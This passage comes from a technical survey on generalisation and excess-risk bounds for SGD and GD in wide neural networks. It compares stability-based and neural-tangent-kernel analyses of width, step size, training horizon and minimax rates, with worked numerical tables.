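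| Bounded second derivative φ″ | Limits the downward curvature to order 1/√m |
| Bounded inputs and labels | Makes these limits hold for every example |
| Bounded starting loss | Limits how far SGD can travel |
| Fixed output weights ±1/√m | Keeps the Hessian block-diagonal, with small blocks |
| η ≤ 1/(2ρ) | Lets the fall in loss outweigh the squared gradient |
| m of order (ηT)³ | Stops the effect of downward curvature from building up |
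| Regularity exponent α | Turns the approximation term into a rate |

The stability theorem uses all of these except the last.

### The activation function

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent meet all three conditions on φ. Boundedness of φ matters least. It affects only the smoothness constant, by bounding the residual at all weights, including those SGD never reaches. Within distance R of the starting weights, the residual is at most 1 + R even if φ is unbounded, so the upward curvature there is at most 1 + (1 + R)/√m. For a horizon of 100 and a million units, this is 1.015, compared with about 2 for the bound that covers all weights. Richards and Kuzborskij expect that one can easily drop boundedness by analysing smoothness only near the training path. This would allow unbounded activations such as softplus, log(1 + e^u), a smooth approximation of ReLU.

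The bound on φ″ is harder to remove. We can approximate ReLU with the softplus s·log(1 + e^(u/s)) by making s small, but its largest second derivative is 1/(4s). The width condition contains the square of that number, so making s ten times smaller multiplies the required width by about a hundred, and no finite width satisfies the condition in the limit where softplus becomes ReLU.

For ReLU itself, φ′ jumps from 0 to 1 where a unit's input crosses zero. If 1% of the units have inputs on opposite sides of zero in two runs for some example, the gradients on that example differ by about 10% of the residual, whatever the width. The gradients can differ this much even when the runs are very close together, if enough units have inputs near zero, so the proof can no longer bound the difference in gradients by a constant times the distance between the runs.

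Other methods do cover ReLU. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent (GD) on networks with one hidden layer converges at a rate of 1/T, and that its iterates stay in small balls around the starting weights or a reference network. For deep networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) notes that earlier bounds either required smooth activations or grew exponentially with depth.

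### Inputs, labels and the starting loss

The length of the inputs depends largely on the choice of units. Doubling it makes the width condition 36 times stricter at the same horizon. But halving all the weights then gives the same predictions and halves the distance between any two networks, so a quarter of the horizon is enough. This shorter horizon relaxes the width condition by a factor of 64. The step size must also be scaled to the units. If each of 1,000 input coordinates is about 1 in size, ρ is about 2,000 and the largest permitted step size is 0.00025.

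Labels matter more, because a single outlier can greatly increase the width the SGD theorem requires. SGD's travel bound holds for every sequence of draws, including one that picks the worst example at every step. If one label is 10 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the limit on the starting loss rises from 0.5 to 50 and the required width grows by a factor of about 3,000. GD's travel bound depends only on the average starting loss, which one such label among 10,000 raises by about 0.005.

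The starting loss also depends on the signs of the output weights. If a million sigmoid units all start with zero weights and have output weight +1/√m, the network's initial output is 500 and the loss on a label of 0 is 125,000. Pairing units with opposite signs avoids this problem, and random signs usually keep the output of order 1.

### Output weights, step size and width

If training also changed the output weights μ_k, the Hessian of the network would gain the mixed derivatives

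∂²f/∂μ_k∂w_k = φ′(⟨w_k, x⟩) x

These are of order 1 instead of 1/√m, so the loss would not become closer to convex as the network widened. We can recover the factor 1/√m by writing μ_k = a_k/√m and training a_k, which is equivalent to dividing the step size for μ_k by m. The proof would still have to show that no a_k becomes large.

The limit η ≤ 1/(2ρ) is stricter than parts of the proof require. The travel bound holds for η up to 1/ρ, and the training bound holds for any η below 1/ρ, though its constants grow as η approaches 1/ρ. To control how fast two runs separate, Lei and colleagues use a lemma from Richards and Kuzborskij, who state it for η ≤ 1/(2ρ).

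For a network of fixed width, the width condition also limits the training horizon and so forces early stopping. This helps when the labels are noisy, but Richards and Kuzborskij point out that it is a drawback for noise-free data, where one might want to train indefinitely on a fixed sample.

### The regularity exponent can depend on the width

The assumption about α is the hardest to check, because computing the approximation term Λ would require minimising the unknown population risk over all networks. Training with different penalties and measuring the loss on held-out data gives estimates for a few penalties and widths, but the assumption covers every penalty s > 0.

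It must also hold with the same constant as n grows, even though the theorem then calls for wider networks. An example shows how this can fail. Suppose the target function is a single unit, tanh(⟨v, x⟩), and all the weights of a tanh network start at zero. Since each output weight is only 1/√m, one way to reproduce the target is to set √m units with positive output weights to v. The squared distance from the start is then √m‖v‖², so the penalty in the approximation term is

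√m‖v‖²/(ηT)

With m = (ηT)³, this equals √(ηT)‖v‖², so longer training makes the bound worse. Longer training requires a wider network, and in a wider network this solution is further from the starting weights. Random starting weights may allow a closer solution, because tiny changes to all the units can then combine into a curved function.

### Smaller output weights and a third layer

Wang, Lei and colleagues, in *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, make the dependence on width explicit. Their paper is the 2025 journal version of *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*. It studies GD on networks with output weights ±m^(−c), where c lies between ½ and 1. In place of α, the authors assume that the best network satisfies

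‖W*‖ ≤ m^(1/2 − q)

for some q between 0 and 1. A larger q means a simpler problem.

Their excess risk theorem requires a width of order (ηT)^(3/(2c)). For ηT = 100, ignoring constants, this is a million units at c = ½, 10,000 at c = ¾ and 1,000 at c = 1.

With q fixed, smaller output weights therefore need less width, but changing c also changes the problem. The output of W* can differ from that of a network with zero weights by at most order m^(1 − c − q). As Wang and colleagues point out, this difference shrinks to zero as the network widens unless c + q ≤ 1. Their corollary for the rate 1/√n requires c/3 + q > ½ and, for c below ¾, c + q ≥ 1. Under these conditions, the difference can avoid shrinking to zero only if c + q = 1 and c is below ¾. The table gives the smallest width that the corollary allows in that case and, for comparison, the smallest width with q fixed at ½.

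| c | Width with q = ½ | Width if the target does not vanish (q = 1 − c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^1.5 | n^1.5 |
| 0.6 | n^1.25 | n^2.5 |
| 0.7 | n^1.07 | n^7.5 |
| 1 | n^0.75 | no guarantee |

For a target of fixed size, smaller output weights raise the required width because they also shrink the gradients, so the network needs a longer training horizon to change its output by the same amount. This agrees with Richards and Rabbat's concern that such scaling requires larger hidden weights.

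For GD, Wang and colleagues also remove the assumption that no iterate predicts better than the comparison network V. This assumption is hard to verify in practice. They observe that no iterate can predict better than W*, so it can improve on V by at most L(V) − L(W*), which is no more than Λ. They leave open whether their analysis extends to SGD, but this step appears to carry over. In the SGD proof, it adds 4ηTΛ to the bound on the squared distance from V. The stability theorem's width condition gives κ ≤ 1/(4ηT), where κ is the limit on downward curvature, so the width penalty rises by at most Λ and only the constant in the final bound changes.

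Wang and colleagues also analyse three-layer networks in which GD trains both hidden layers and the output weights stay fixed. The smoothness constant now depends on the size of the weights, so the proof cannot assume in advance that it is bounded. They first prove a crude bound of ηt·m^(2c − 1) on how far the weights travel in t steps, use it to show that smoothness stays bounded if the network is wide enough, and then recover the usual travel bound of order √(ηt). At c = ½, the crude bound contains a term that doubles with every step, and this case remains open. For c ≥ 9/16 and q ≥ ½, a width of order (ηT)⁴ gives a rate of 1/√n. At q = ½, that width is of order n², or roughly 100 million units for 10,000 examples.

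The three-layer result has the same weakness. If the activation is tanh and ‖W*‖ ≤ 1, as q ≥ ½ implies, the output of the best network is at most m^(1 − 2c). For labels between −1 and 1, always predicting zero then has excess risk of at most m^(1 − 2c) too. With m = n², this is at most 1/√n when c ≥ 5/8, so in that range the guarantee is no better than one could get without training.

### Is this the kernel regime?

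In the kernel regime, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, so training resembles a kernel method. Lei and colleagues describe their result as "outside of the NTK regime", where NTK is the neural tangent kernel, the similarity function given by the network's gradients at the starting weights. We can test this description with a calculation that they do not make. Every eigenvalue of the network's Hessian is at most 1/√m in absolute value, so Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the linear approximation:

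|f_W(x) − f_{W_0}(x) − ⟨∇f_{W_0}(x), W − W_0⟩| ≤ ‖W − W_0‖²/(2√m)

SGD travels at most √(2ηT), so the error is at most ηT/√m. If m is of order (ηT)³, the error is at most of order (ηT)^(−1/2). The table sets m = (ηT)³.

| Horizon ηT | Width m | Greatest distance travelled | Greatest error of the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1 million | 14.1 | 0.10 |
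| 1,000 | 1 billion | 44.7 | 0.03 |

For labels between −1 and 1, the constants in the stability theorem give an error below 0.01 at a horizon of 100. The networks that the SGD theorem covers are therefore nearly linear in their weights throughout training, and longer training requires them to be even closer to linear. This goes slightly beyond the result in *Fit without fear*, which concerns a ball of fixed radius around the starting weights. Here the radius grows with the horizon, but the width grows fast enough to keep the networks nearly linear.

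The networks also fit the definition of lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018), which requires the loss to fall substantially while the gradient of the network's output hardly changes. By the same Hessian bound, this gradient changes by at most √(2ηT/m). For a horizon ηT of 100 and a million units, that is 0.014, while the gradient itself can have length up to 1.

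However, the calculation compares the network with a linear model at the same weights, and does not prove that training the linear model would lead to those weights. An error of ηT/√m in each prediction could add up over a horizon of ηT and shift the weights by order (ηT)²/√m. At the cubic width, this shift is of order √(ηT), as much as the weights travel altogether. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the two training runs is informative only for widths well above (ηT)⁵.

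The GD theorem that bounds only the generalisation gap allows more nonlinear behaviour. For horizons up to n^(2/3), it requires a width of order only (ηT)². At that width, the bound on the linearisation error no longer shrinks as the horizon grows.

Lei and colleagues base their description partly on the step size. They allow η up to 1/(2ρ), which does not depend on m or n, whereas a kernel analysis they cite requires η ≤ 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix. That contrast depends on how one scales the network and the loss. With output weights ±1/√m and a loss averaged over the examples, the output's gradient has norm at most 1. The relevant eigenvalue is therefore also at most 1, so the kernel condition allows steps of up to 2 at any width.

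Their case is stronger on the proof's assumptions. Richards and Kuzborskij emphasise that the stability approach needs no lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues and no random initialisation, since it holds for any starting weights with bounded loss. They also recover an earlier kernel-based risk bound by choosing a particular comparison network, so their bound is at least as tight. The width requirement can be much smaller too. Lei and colleagues mention a kernel-based analysis of SGD for ReLU networks that needs a width of at least order n⁸, while their own theorem needs n^1.5 at α = 1, although the two results cover different activations and rates. The proof therefore does not rely on the kernel, but the networks it covers are still close to kernel models.

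### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz route

Another approach replaces near-convexity with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires a constant ν > 0 such that, in the region that training visits,

½‖∇L_S(W)‖² ≥ ν(L_S(W) − min L_S)

GD therefore cannot get stuck at a poor stationary point. With η = 1/ρ, each GD step multiplies the excess training loss by at most 1 − ν/ρ, even if the loss is not convex.

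The condition also gives stability. Suppose W minimises the training loss and every single-example gradient has norm at most G. Replacing one of the n examples changes the gradient of the training loss at W by at most 2G/n. The condition then guarantees that the new training loss has a minimiser within 2G/(νn) of W. This bound does not depend on the number of steps, so this approach does not need early stopping.

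However, training may find a different minimiser from the new one near W. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, which developed this approach, describes simple networks with several local minima for which SGD is stable but GD is not.

For wide networks, the problem is the condition number ρ/ν, which appears divided by n in the bound on the generalisation gap. The value of ν that proofs can guarantee is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n kernel matrix divided by n. If no gradient of the output is longer than 1, the n eigenvalues of that scaled matrix add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/n. The condition number is then at least ρn, and the bound is at least of order ρ however many examples there are, while the loss itself starts at ½ or less. The estimate that Richards and Kuzborskij cite for typical random inputs, of order n/d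 in input dimension d, leads to the same conclusion.

ν can be small when the training set contains near-duplicate inputs. If two inputs are almost the same but have different labels, fitting both requires the network to change its output at one without changing it at the other. The gradients of these two outputs with respect to the weights are almost equal, so the training loss can be well above its minimum even when its gradient is small.

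*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that the condition fails for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with more units than the target function, even in a small neighbourhood of a global minimum at which the loss is differentiable.

### Average guarantees and guarantees for a single run

Lei and colleagues bound only the expected excess risk, so a single network trained on one sample may have a higher excess risk than the bound. The chance that its excess risk exceeds 100 times the expectation is at most 1%. A high-probability bound would typically replace the factor of 100 with a multiple of log(100), which is about 4.6. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024) argue in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)* that high-probability bounds are more informative in practice because people usually train a model only a few times.

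Uniform stability can give high-probability bounds, whereas on-average model stability gives bounds in expectation (*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, 2026). An average can hide rare samples on which the algorithm is very unstable. But uniform stability can be too strong a requirement for large non-convex models, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

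We can see this in the GD proof of Lei and colleagues. Its bound of order (ηT)^(3/2)/n on the distance between two runs holds for any two samples that differ in one example. Along those runs, the gradient of the loss can have a length of order √(ηT). The loss therefore changes by at most the product of these two quantities, which is of order (ηT)²/n, uniformly over samples. At the horizon recommended for α = 1, where ηT is of order √n, this product is of order 1, so the high-probability bound would be useless. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem for random algorithms on smooth non-convex losses, where known methods give stability of order T/n, which means little once T exceeds n.

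Bounding the generalisation gaps of all networks near V at once does not avoid the problem either. The estimate bounds the distance between the weights and V only on average, so an individual run may leave that neighbourhood.

Even with perfect stability, where the trained network doesn't depend on the data, the generalisation gap still varies by order 1/√n because the empirical risk changes from sample to sample. Zhu and colleagues therefore bound the excess risk and obtain high-probability rates as fast as 1/n². These results require strong convexity, which overparameterised networks lack.

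With enough data, we can get higher confidence from the existing theorem by splitting, say, 10,000 examples into five parts, training a network on each, stopping each at a random step and choosing between them using held-out examples. Each network's excess risk has at most a 1/e chance (about 37%) of exceeding e times its expected value. The five networks are independent, so the chance that this happens for all of them is at most 0.7%. For α = 1, using a fifth of the data raises each network's bound by a factor of √5, so with at least 99.3% probability, at least one network is within about six times the original bound. A single network trained on all the data would need a factor of about 150 for the same confidence. Choosing between the networks adds some error, which shrinks as the held-out set grows.

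## Can SGD reach the best possible rate for regression?

When labels are noisy, the stability bound of Lei and colleagues falls no faster than 1/√n, however regular the target is. Some regression problems allow faster rates, and kernel theory shows that SGD can reach them if the network is wide enough. The kernel results measure excess risk against the best of all functions, which for the squared loss is the function f* that gives the average label at each input. The excess risk of any predictor is then half its mean squared distance from f*.

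### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, describes how training on one input changes the prediction at another. Suppose SGD takes a step on the example (x_i, y_i). If the network is linear in its weights, the step changes its prediction at x by

−η(f(x_i) − y_i) K_m(x, x_i)

where K_m(x, x′) = ⟨∇f_{W_0}(x), ∇f_{W_0}(x′)⟩ is the inner product of the network's gradients at the starting weights. For the network with one hidden layer, this is an average over units:

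K_m(x, x′) = ⟨x, x′⟩ × (1/m) Σ_k φ′(⟨w_{k,0}, x⟩) φ′(⟨w_{k,0}, x′⟩)

If the starting weights are random and independent, the average approaches a fixed function K as the width grows. With ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights and inputs of length 1, K is proportional to cos θ × (1 − θ/π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. With this K, a step that raises the prediction at x_i by 0.03 raises it by 0.01 at an input 60° away and doesn't change it at an input 90° away.

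Training with a fixed kernel is linear regression with a very large, possibly infinite, number of directions. The directions are now functions Φ_1, Φ_2, … of the input, called eigenfunctions, which satisfy

E[K(x, X)Φ_i(X)] = λ_i Φ_i(x)

where the expectation is over a random input X. The eigenvalue λ_i takes the place of the curvature. If gradient descent (GD) could use the population risk, T steps would fit a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^T of the target along Φ_i, as in least squares.

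### Smoothness, capacity and the minimax rate

How fast the excess risk can fall depends on two exponents. The first, β, measures how strongly the target is concentrated in directions with large eigenvalues. Let b_i be the coefficient of f* along Φ_i. The source condition requires

Σ_i b_i²/λ_i^(2β) ≤ B²

for some β > 0 and some finite B. A larger β forces the coefficients in flat directions to be smaller, so the target is smoother. At β = ½, the sum is the squared distance that the weights of an infinitely wide linearised network must travel to represent f*. A target with β ≥ ½ therefore lies within a finite distance of the starting weights, while for smaller β there may be no such solution.

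The second exponent, γ, measures capacity, or how many directions training can fit over a given horizon. The effective dimension

N(s) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + s)

is roughly the number of eigenvalues above s, because each much larger eigenvalue adds nearly 1 and each much smaller one adds almost nothing. The capacity assumption is N(s) ≤ c·s^(−γ) for every s > 0, with γ between 0 and 1. If λ_i = 1/i², for instance, N(0.01) is about 15 and N(0.0001) is about 157, so γ = ½. The eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a finite sum, and N(s) is at most that sum divided by s, so γ = 1 always works.

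After a horizon of ηT, GD has fitted most of the signal in directions with eigenvalues above 1/(ηT). There are about (ηT)^γ of them, and label noise adds an error of order 1/n in each. The source condition limits the unfitted signal to order (ηT)^(−2β). The excess risk is therefore of order

(ηT)^(−2β) + (ηT)^γ/n

The two terms are equal when ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ)), and each is then n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for every problem with the given β and γ. *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) states the lower bound for kernels whose i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−1/γ). For any method, the squared error on some problem in the class exceeds a small constant times this rate, with probability approaching 1 as n grows and the constant shrinks.

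| β | γ | Best horizon ηT for n = 10,000 | Minimax rate | Value for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1 | 464 | n^(−0.33) | 0.046 |
| ½ | 1 | 100 | n^(−0.5) | 0.01 |
| ½ | ½ | 464 | n^(−0.67) | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | n^(−0.67) | 0.0022 |
| 1 | ½ | 40 | n^(−0.8) | 0.0006 |

A smoother target needs less training because more of its signal lies in steep directions. Lower capacity makes longer training worthwhile because fewer directions pick up noise.

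The minimax rate can still be slow. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the i-th eigenvalue is of order i^(−d/(d−1)). This gives γ = 1 − 1/d, which is almost the worst case, γ = 1, when d is large. Large values of β also become harder to achieve as d grows, because a target on this sphere needs roughly βd derivatives to satisfy the source condition. For example, β = ½ requires about five derivatives when d = 10 and 500 when d = 1000. If the target has only two derivatives, the minimax rate is n^(−0.31) when d = 10 and n^(−0.004) when d = 1000.

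### Shallow networks: from exponential to polynomial width

Earlier kernel analyses of neural networks relied on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. Nitanda and Suzuki point out that this eigenvalue tends to zero as the sample grows, so the resulting rates are generally slower than 1/√n. They avoided relying on it and gave the first proof that SGD on a neural network can reach the minimax rate.

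Their algorithm trains both layers of a smooth network with one hidden layer. It uses each example once, adds a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights, and returns the average of the weights over all steps. With a constant step size, the best penalty strength is n^(−1/(2β+γ)), the reciprocal of the horizon in the calculation above. This is the usual correspondence between early stopping and ridge regression.

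The result has two main limitations. The required width grows exponentially with the number of examples, and the rate stops improving once β exceeds 1. The second arises because a penalty of strength s leaves a fraction s/(λ + s) of the signal unfitted, even in steep directions. With λ = 1 and s = 0.025, this fraction is 2.4%. GD over the matching horizon of 40 leaves only about exp(−40) in the same direction, so its rate can keep improving for much smoother targets.

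Nitanda and Suzuki also tested how much the match between the target and the kernel matters. Each of their network's two layers has its own kernel, and the NTK is the sum of the two. They built targets from the leading eigenfunctions of one layer's kernel or of the sum, and trained the output layer, the hidden layer or both. For a target built from one layer's kernel, the test error fell faster when they trained that layer or both layers than when they trained only the other layer. The smoothness β therefore depends on both the target and the kernel, so the same function can be harder to learn for some networks than for others.

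Nguyen and Mücke (*How many Neurons do we need?*, 2023) replaced the penalty with early stopping and proved that GD with a constant step size reaches the minimax rate after about n^(1/(2β+γ)) steps, for any β > 0 with 2β + γ > 1. If β ≥ ½, a width of order n^(2β/(2β+γ)) is enough, up to logarithms and powers of the input dimension.

At β = ½ and γ = 1, this width is only √n, compared with n^1.5 in the stability analysis of GD. The saving comes from a tighter bound on how far the weights travel. For β ≥ ½, Nguyen and Mücke prove that GD keeps them within 160·log T of their starting values, whereas the stability proof allows a distance of √(ηT). However, after 100 steps their bound is about 740, while √(ηT) is at most 10, and theirs becomes the smaller of the two only when T is in the millions. The width can also include a factor as large as d⁵, where d is the input dimension, which is 100,000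 for ten inputs.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Cao, Guo and Shi, 2024) reduced the width required for SGD from exponential to polynomial. It studied the last iterate of a single pass, with a penalty and step sizes that shrink like t^(−2β/(2β+1)). For β between ½ and 1, a width of order n^(1+5/(2β+1)) gives a rate of n^(−2β/(2β+1)). For the smoother targets in this range, the exponent is worse by an arbitrarily small amount.

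This rate is minimax-optimal only if γ = 1. The bound of Cao and colleagues contains a noise term of the same order as the final step size, because the last iterate still fluctuates with the most recent examples. Smaller steps would reduce the noise, but with only n steps the horizon would then be too short to fit the signal. SGD can avoid this conflict by averaging its weights, as in Nitanda and Suzuki's algorithm, or by taking more than n steps.

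### From a deep network to the target

Two 2026 papers by Zhou and co-authors take the second route and extend the theory to deep networks, one with ReLU activations and the other with smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Both study a standard fully connected network with L hidden layers of m units each. SGD trains all the hidden layers with a constant step size and no penalty, and the guarantees apply to the last iterate.

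The proofs for shallow networks do not extend directly to deep ones because they use the effective dimension of the finite-width kernel K_m. With one hidden layer, K_m is an average of independent terms, one per unit, so its effective dimension is close to that of K. In a deep network, the gradient for one unit also depends on the weights in other layers, so the terms are no longer independent. The two papers therefore compare training under K_m directly with training under K, which requires only the effective dimension of K.

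The comparison goes through a chain of predictors:

trained network → linearised network → kernel SGD with K_m → kernel GD with K_m → kernel GD with K → f*

At each link, the proof bounds the mean squared difference between two predictors. The orders below are for smooth activations and omit depth and logarithmic factors.

We compare the trained network with a linearised network, which has the same weights but uses the linear approximation around the starting weights. Under GD, the weights stay within 2√(ηT) of where they started. In this region, the Hessian of a deep network is at most of order √(ηT/m), compared with 1/√m for one hidden layer. By Taylor's theorem, the squared difference between the two networks' predictions is at most of order (ηT)³/m.

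The linearised network still differs from the result of kernel training because its weights come from training the original network. At each step of GD, the gradients and residuals differ slightly from those in the kernel method, which adds an error of order η(ηT)^(3/2)/√m to the function. Over T steps these errors can add up to (ηT)^(5/2)/√m, which is (ηT)⁵/m after squaring. The final bound for SGD has the same power of ηT. For GD, Zhou and colleagues remove a factor of ηT by showing that later steps shrink the earlier errors.

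Kernel SGD and kernel GD use the same kernel and sample, but SGD computes each gradient from one example. The difference between this gradient and the full one averages to zero at each step, but it still leaves a squared error of order η. Making the network wider does not reduce this error.

The finite-width kernel K_m differs from its infinite-width limit K by at most δ over all pairs of inputs, where δ is of order √(d/m). Replacing K_m with K changes the predictions on the training inputs by order ηδ in each step, which grows to order ηTδ over T steps. These changes also affect the residuals used to update the predictions at other inputs, which adds another factor of ηT. The final predictions therefore differ by at most order (ηT)²δ, and their squared difference is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m.

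To bound the gap between kernel gradient descent and the target, the proof uses established results for kernel methods, which give the two terms (ηT)^(−2β) and (ηT)^γ/n from the earlier calculation. These results require the horizon ηT to be below roughly n/log n, because n examples are too few to reliably estimate directions with eigenvalues much below log(n)/n. The best horizon, n^(1/(2β+γ)), meets this condition for large n if 2β + γ > 1.

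Adding the links gives an excess risk for SGD of at most order

d(ηT)⁵/m + η + (ηT)^γ/n + (ηT)^(−2β)

The first two terms bound the difference between the SGD-trained network and infinite-width kernel GD, and the last two bound the error of kernel GD.

The starting weights simplify this kernel. Zhou and colleagues make the initial output zero by pairing units with opposite output weights in the last hidden layer. The pairing also cancels the initial gradients for all earlier layers, so only the last hidden layer contributes to the kernel. SGD still trains every layer, but in the kernel method at the end of the chain, the earlier layers are fixed random transformations of the input.

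The theorem shows that deep networks can match the kernel rate, but not that depth improves it. For ReLU networks, Nguyen and Mücke cite a result that the kernels of deep and shallow fully connected networks have the same eigenvalue decay.

### Step size, number of steps and width

The last two terms fix the horizon at n^(1/(2β+γ)). The step size must then be small enough for the SGD noise not to exceed the minimax rate, and the network wide enough for the first term not to exceed it either. For smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues recommend:

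- a step size η of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ))
- a number of steps T of order n^((2β+1)/(2β+γ))
- a width m of order d·n^((2β+5)/(2β+γ))

up to depth factors and logarithms.

With β = 1, γ = ½, n = 10,000 and all constants and logarithms set to 1, the step size is about 0.0006 and the number of steps is about 63,000, or roughly six passes. The horizon is 40 and the rate is about 0.0006. The table compares this choice with three others in a network wide enough for the first term to be negligible.

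| Step size η | Steps T | Passes | Signal not fitted | Label noise fitted | SGD noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00215 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.0048 |
| 0.00215 | 63,000 | 6.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0022 | 0.0034 |
| 0.00063 | 63,000 | 6.3 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |
| 0.00006 | 630,000 | 63 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |

In one pass, SGD noise and unfitted signal limit the bound. Running six passes with the same step size fits the signal but leaves the SGD noise unchanged, so the step size has to fall as well. Reducing the step size another tenfold and taking ten times as many steps helps only a little, because the other two errors remain.

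GD reaches the same horizon in about 40 steps with a step size of 1, which takes about 400,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 63,000 for SGD. SGD needs fewer evaluations by a factor of n^(γ/(2β+γ)), which is 6.3 here but 100 at β = ½ and γ = 1. This factor shrinks as γ decreases because SGD then needs more than one pass over the data to reach the faster rate.

The width in the example is about 1.6 × 10^11 times the input dimension. The number of weights between two hidden layers is the square of the width, so no one could train such a network. The full bound also multiplies the rate by the fourth power of log(n/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 11 for 10,000 examples. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most ½, and the bound falls below ½ only at about four million examples.

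ReLU activations require even wider networks. Because their derivative jumps at zero, Zhou and colleagues can show only that the difference between K_m and K shrinks like m^(−1/6), instead of m^(−1/2). Their network-to-kernel error is of order (ηT)⁴/m^(1/3), up to powers of the depth. To bring this below the minimax rate, the width must be at least of order n^((6β+12)/(2β+γ)), which is about 6 × 10^28 in the example, before depth factors. The explicit sample-size condition in the SGD corollary then requires about 4.5 × 10^13 training examples for 90% confidence.

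The ReLU result does scale better with depth. The width it requires grows polynomially in the depth L, though at least as fast as L^20, while the width required for smooth activations grows exponentially. The ReLU proof takes detailed estimates of how signals from a finite training set pass through the layers and extends them to all possible inputs. Zhou and colleagues hope to improve the dependence on depth for smooth activations in future work.

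The table summarises the results. Its width column omits logarithms and depth factors, and its last column gives the power of n in the required width for β = 1 and γ = ½.

| Result | Hidden layers and activation | Algorithm | Targets covered | Excess risk | Width | Power of n in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | One, smooth | One-pass SGD, averaged weights | ½ ≤ β ≤ 1 | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | Exponential in n | – |
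| Nguyen and Mücke | One, smooth | GD | 2β + γ > 1 | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | n^(2β/(2β+γ)) for β ≥ ½, times a power of d | 0.8 |
| Cao and colleagues | One, smooth | One-pass SGD, last iterate | ½ < β ≤ 1 | About n^(−2β/(2β+1)) | n^(1+5/(2β+1)) | 2.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Many, ReLU | SGD, last iterate | 2β + γ > 1 | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | At least n^((6β+12)/(2β+γ)) | 7.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Many, smooth | SGD, last iterate | 2β + γ > 1 | n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) | d·n^((2β+5)/(2β+γ)) | 2.8 |

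### How the kernel and stability bounds compare

At β = ½ and γ = 1, the kernel result for smooth networks agrees with the stability result for α = 1 on the step size, the number of steps and the rate. The agreement extends to less regular targets. In an infinitely wide linearised network, a direction with eigenvalue λ and coefficient b contributes

s·b²/(λ + 2s)

to the approximation term Λ(s). If the source condition holds with β ≤ ½, these contributions add up to at most B²s^(2β), so the regularity assumption holds with α = 2β. Substituting this into the stability rate n^(−α/(1+α)) gives n^(−2β/(2β+1)), the minimax rate for γ = 1.

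The stability bound does not improve beyond β = ½, however, because Λ includes a penalty for moving the weights. This penalty is of order 1/(ηT) even if the target is very smooth. The kernel proof includes only the signal that training leaves unfitted, which can shrink much faster. It also uses the effective dimension to show that label noise affects few directions, whereas the stability bound does not use γ. In the example with β = 1 and γ = ½, the kernel rate is 0.0006 and the stability rate is 0.01.

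The kernel proof, which gives the faster rate, requires a wider network than the stability proof, even when the two rates agree. At β = ½ and γ = 1, it requires a width of order d·n³, where d is the input dimension, compared with n^1.5 for the stability proof. For 10,000 examples, these widths are of order 10^12·d and 10^6. The stability proof needs only enough width to keep downward curvature from building up, which is of order (ηT)³. The kernel proof needs the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of a kernel method to be within the final error of 1/(ηT). At width m, this difference is of order d(ηT)⁵/m, so the width must be of order d(ηT)⁶.

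The two bounds also use different benchmarks. The stability bound does not cover the gap between the best network of the same architecture and f*. When β ≥ ½ and the starting weights are random, this gap is small for wide networks, because some networks with weights near the starting weights approximate f* well. For other targets and architectures, the stability bound could be small even though every network with that architecture predicts poorly.

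When the best network has no error, the stability bound's rate at α = 1 improves to 1/n. The kernel bound's rate at β = ½ and γ = 1 stays at 1/√n, because its noise terms do not depend on the noise level. The stability bound's faster rate does not contradict the minimax lower bound, which covers a class that includes problems with noisy labels.

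## What changes when the task is classification?

When labels are noisy, the regression bounds contain a noise term that grows with the step size or the training horizon. Many classification problems have almost no label noise. People seldom disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a cat or a lorry, for example, so a good classifier can be right on nearly every input. If the data allow such a classifier, long training does little harm, the excess risk can fall at a rate of 1/n, and the width may need to grow only with powers of log n.

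We write the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1, and the network predicts the sign of f_W(x). The usual training loss is the logistic loss, or cross-entropy:

ℓ(W) = log(1 + exp(−y f_W(x)))

The product y f_W(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the network's confidence. The loss is 0.69 when the product is 0, 0.049 when it is 3 and 0.007 when it is 5, and it approaches zero without ever reaching it. If networks can classify all the data correctly with ever greater confidence, the lowest possible risk is zero, so the excess risk equals the population risk.

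### Gradients that shrink with the loss

The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself. Under the earlier assumptions the gradient of the network's output has length at most 1, so

‖∇ℓ(W)‖ ≤ ℓ(W)

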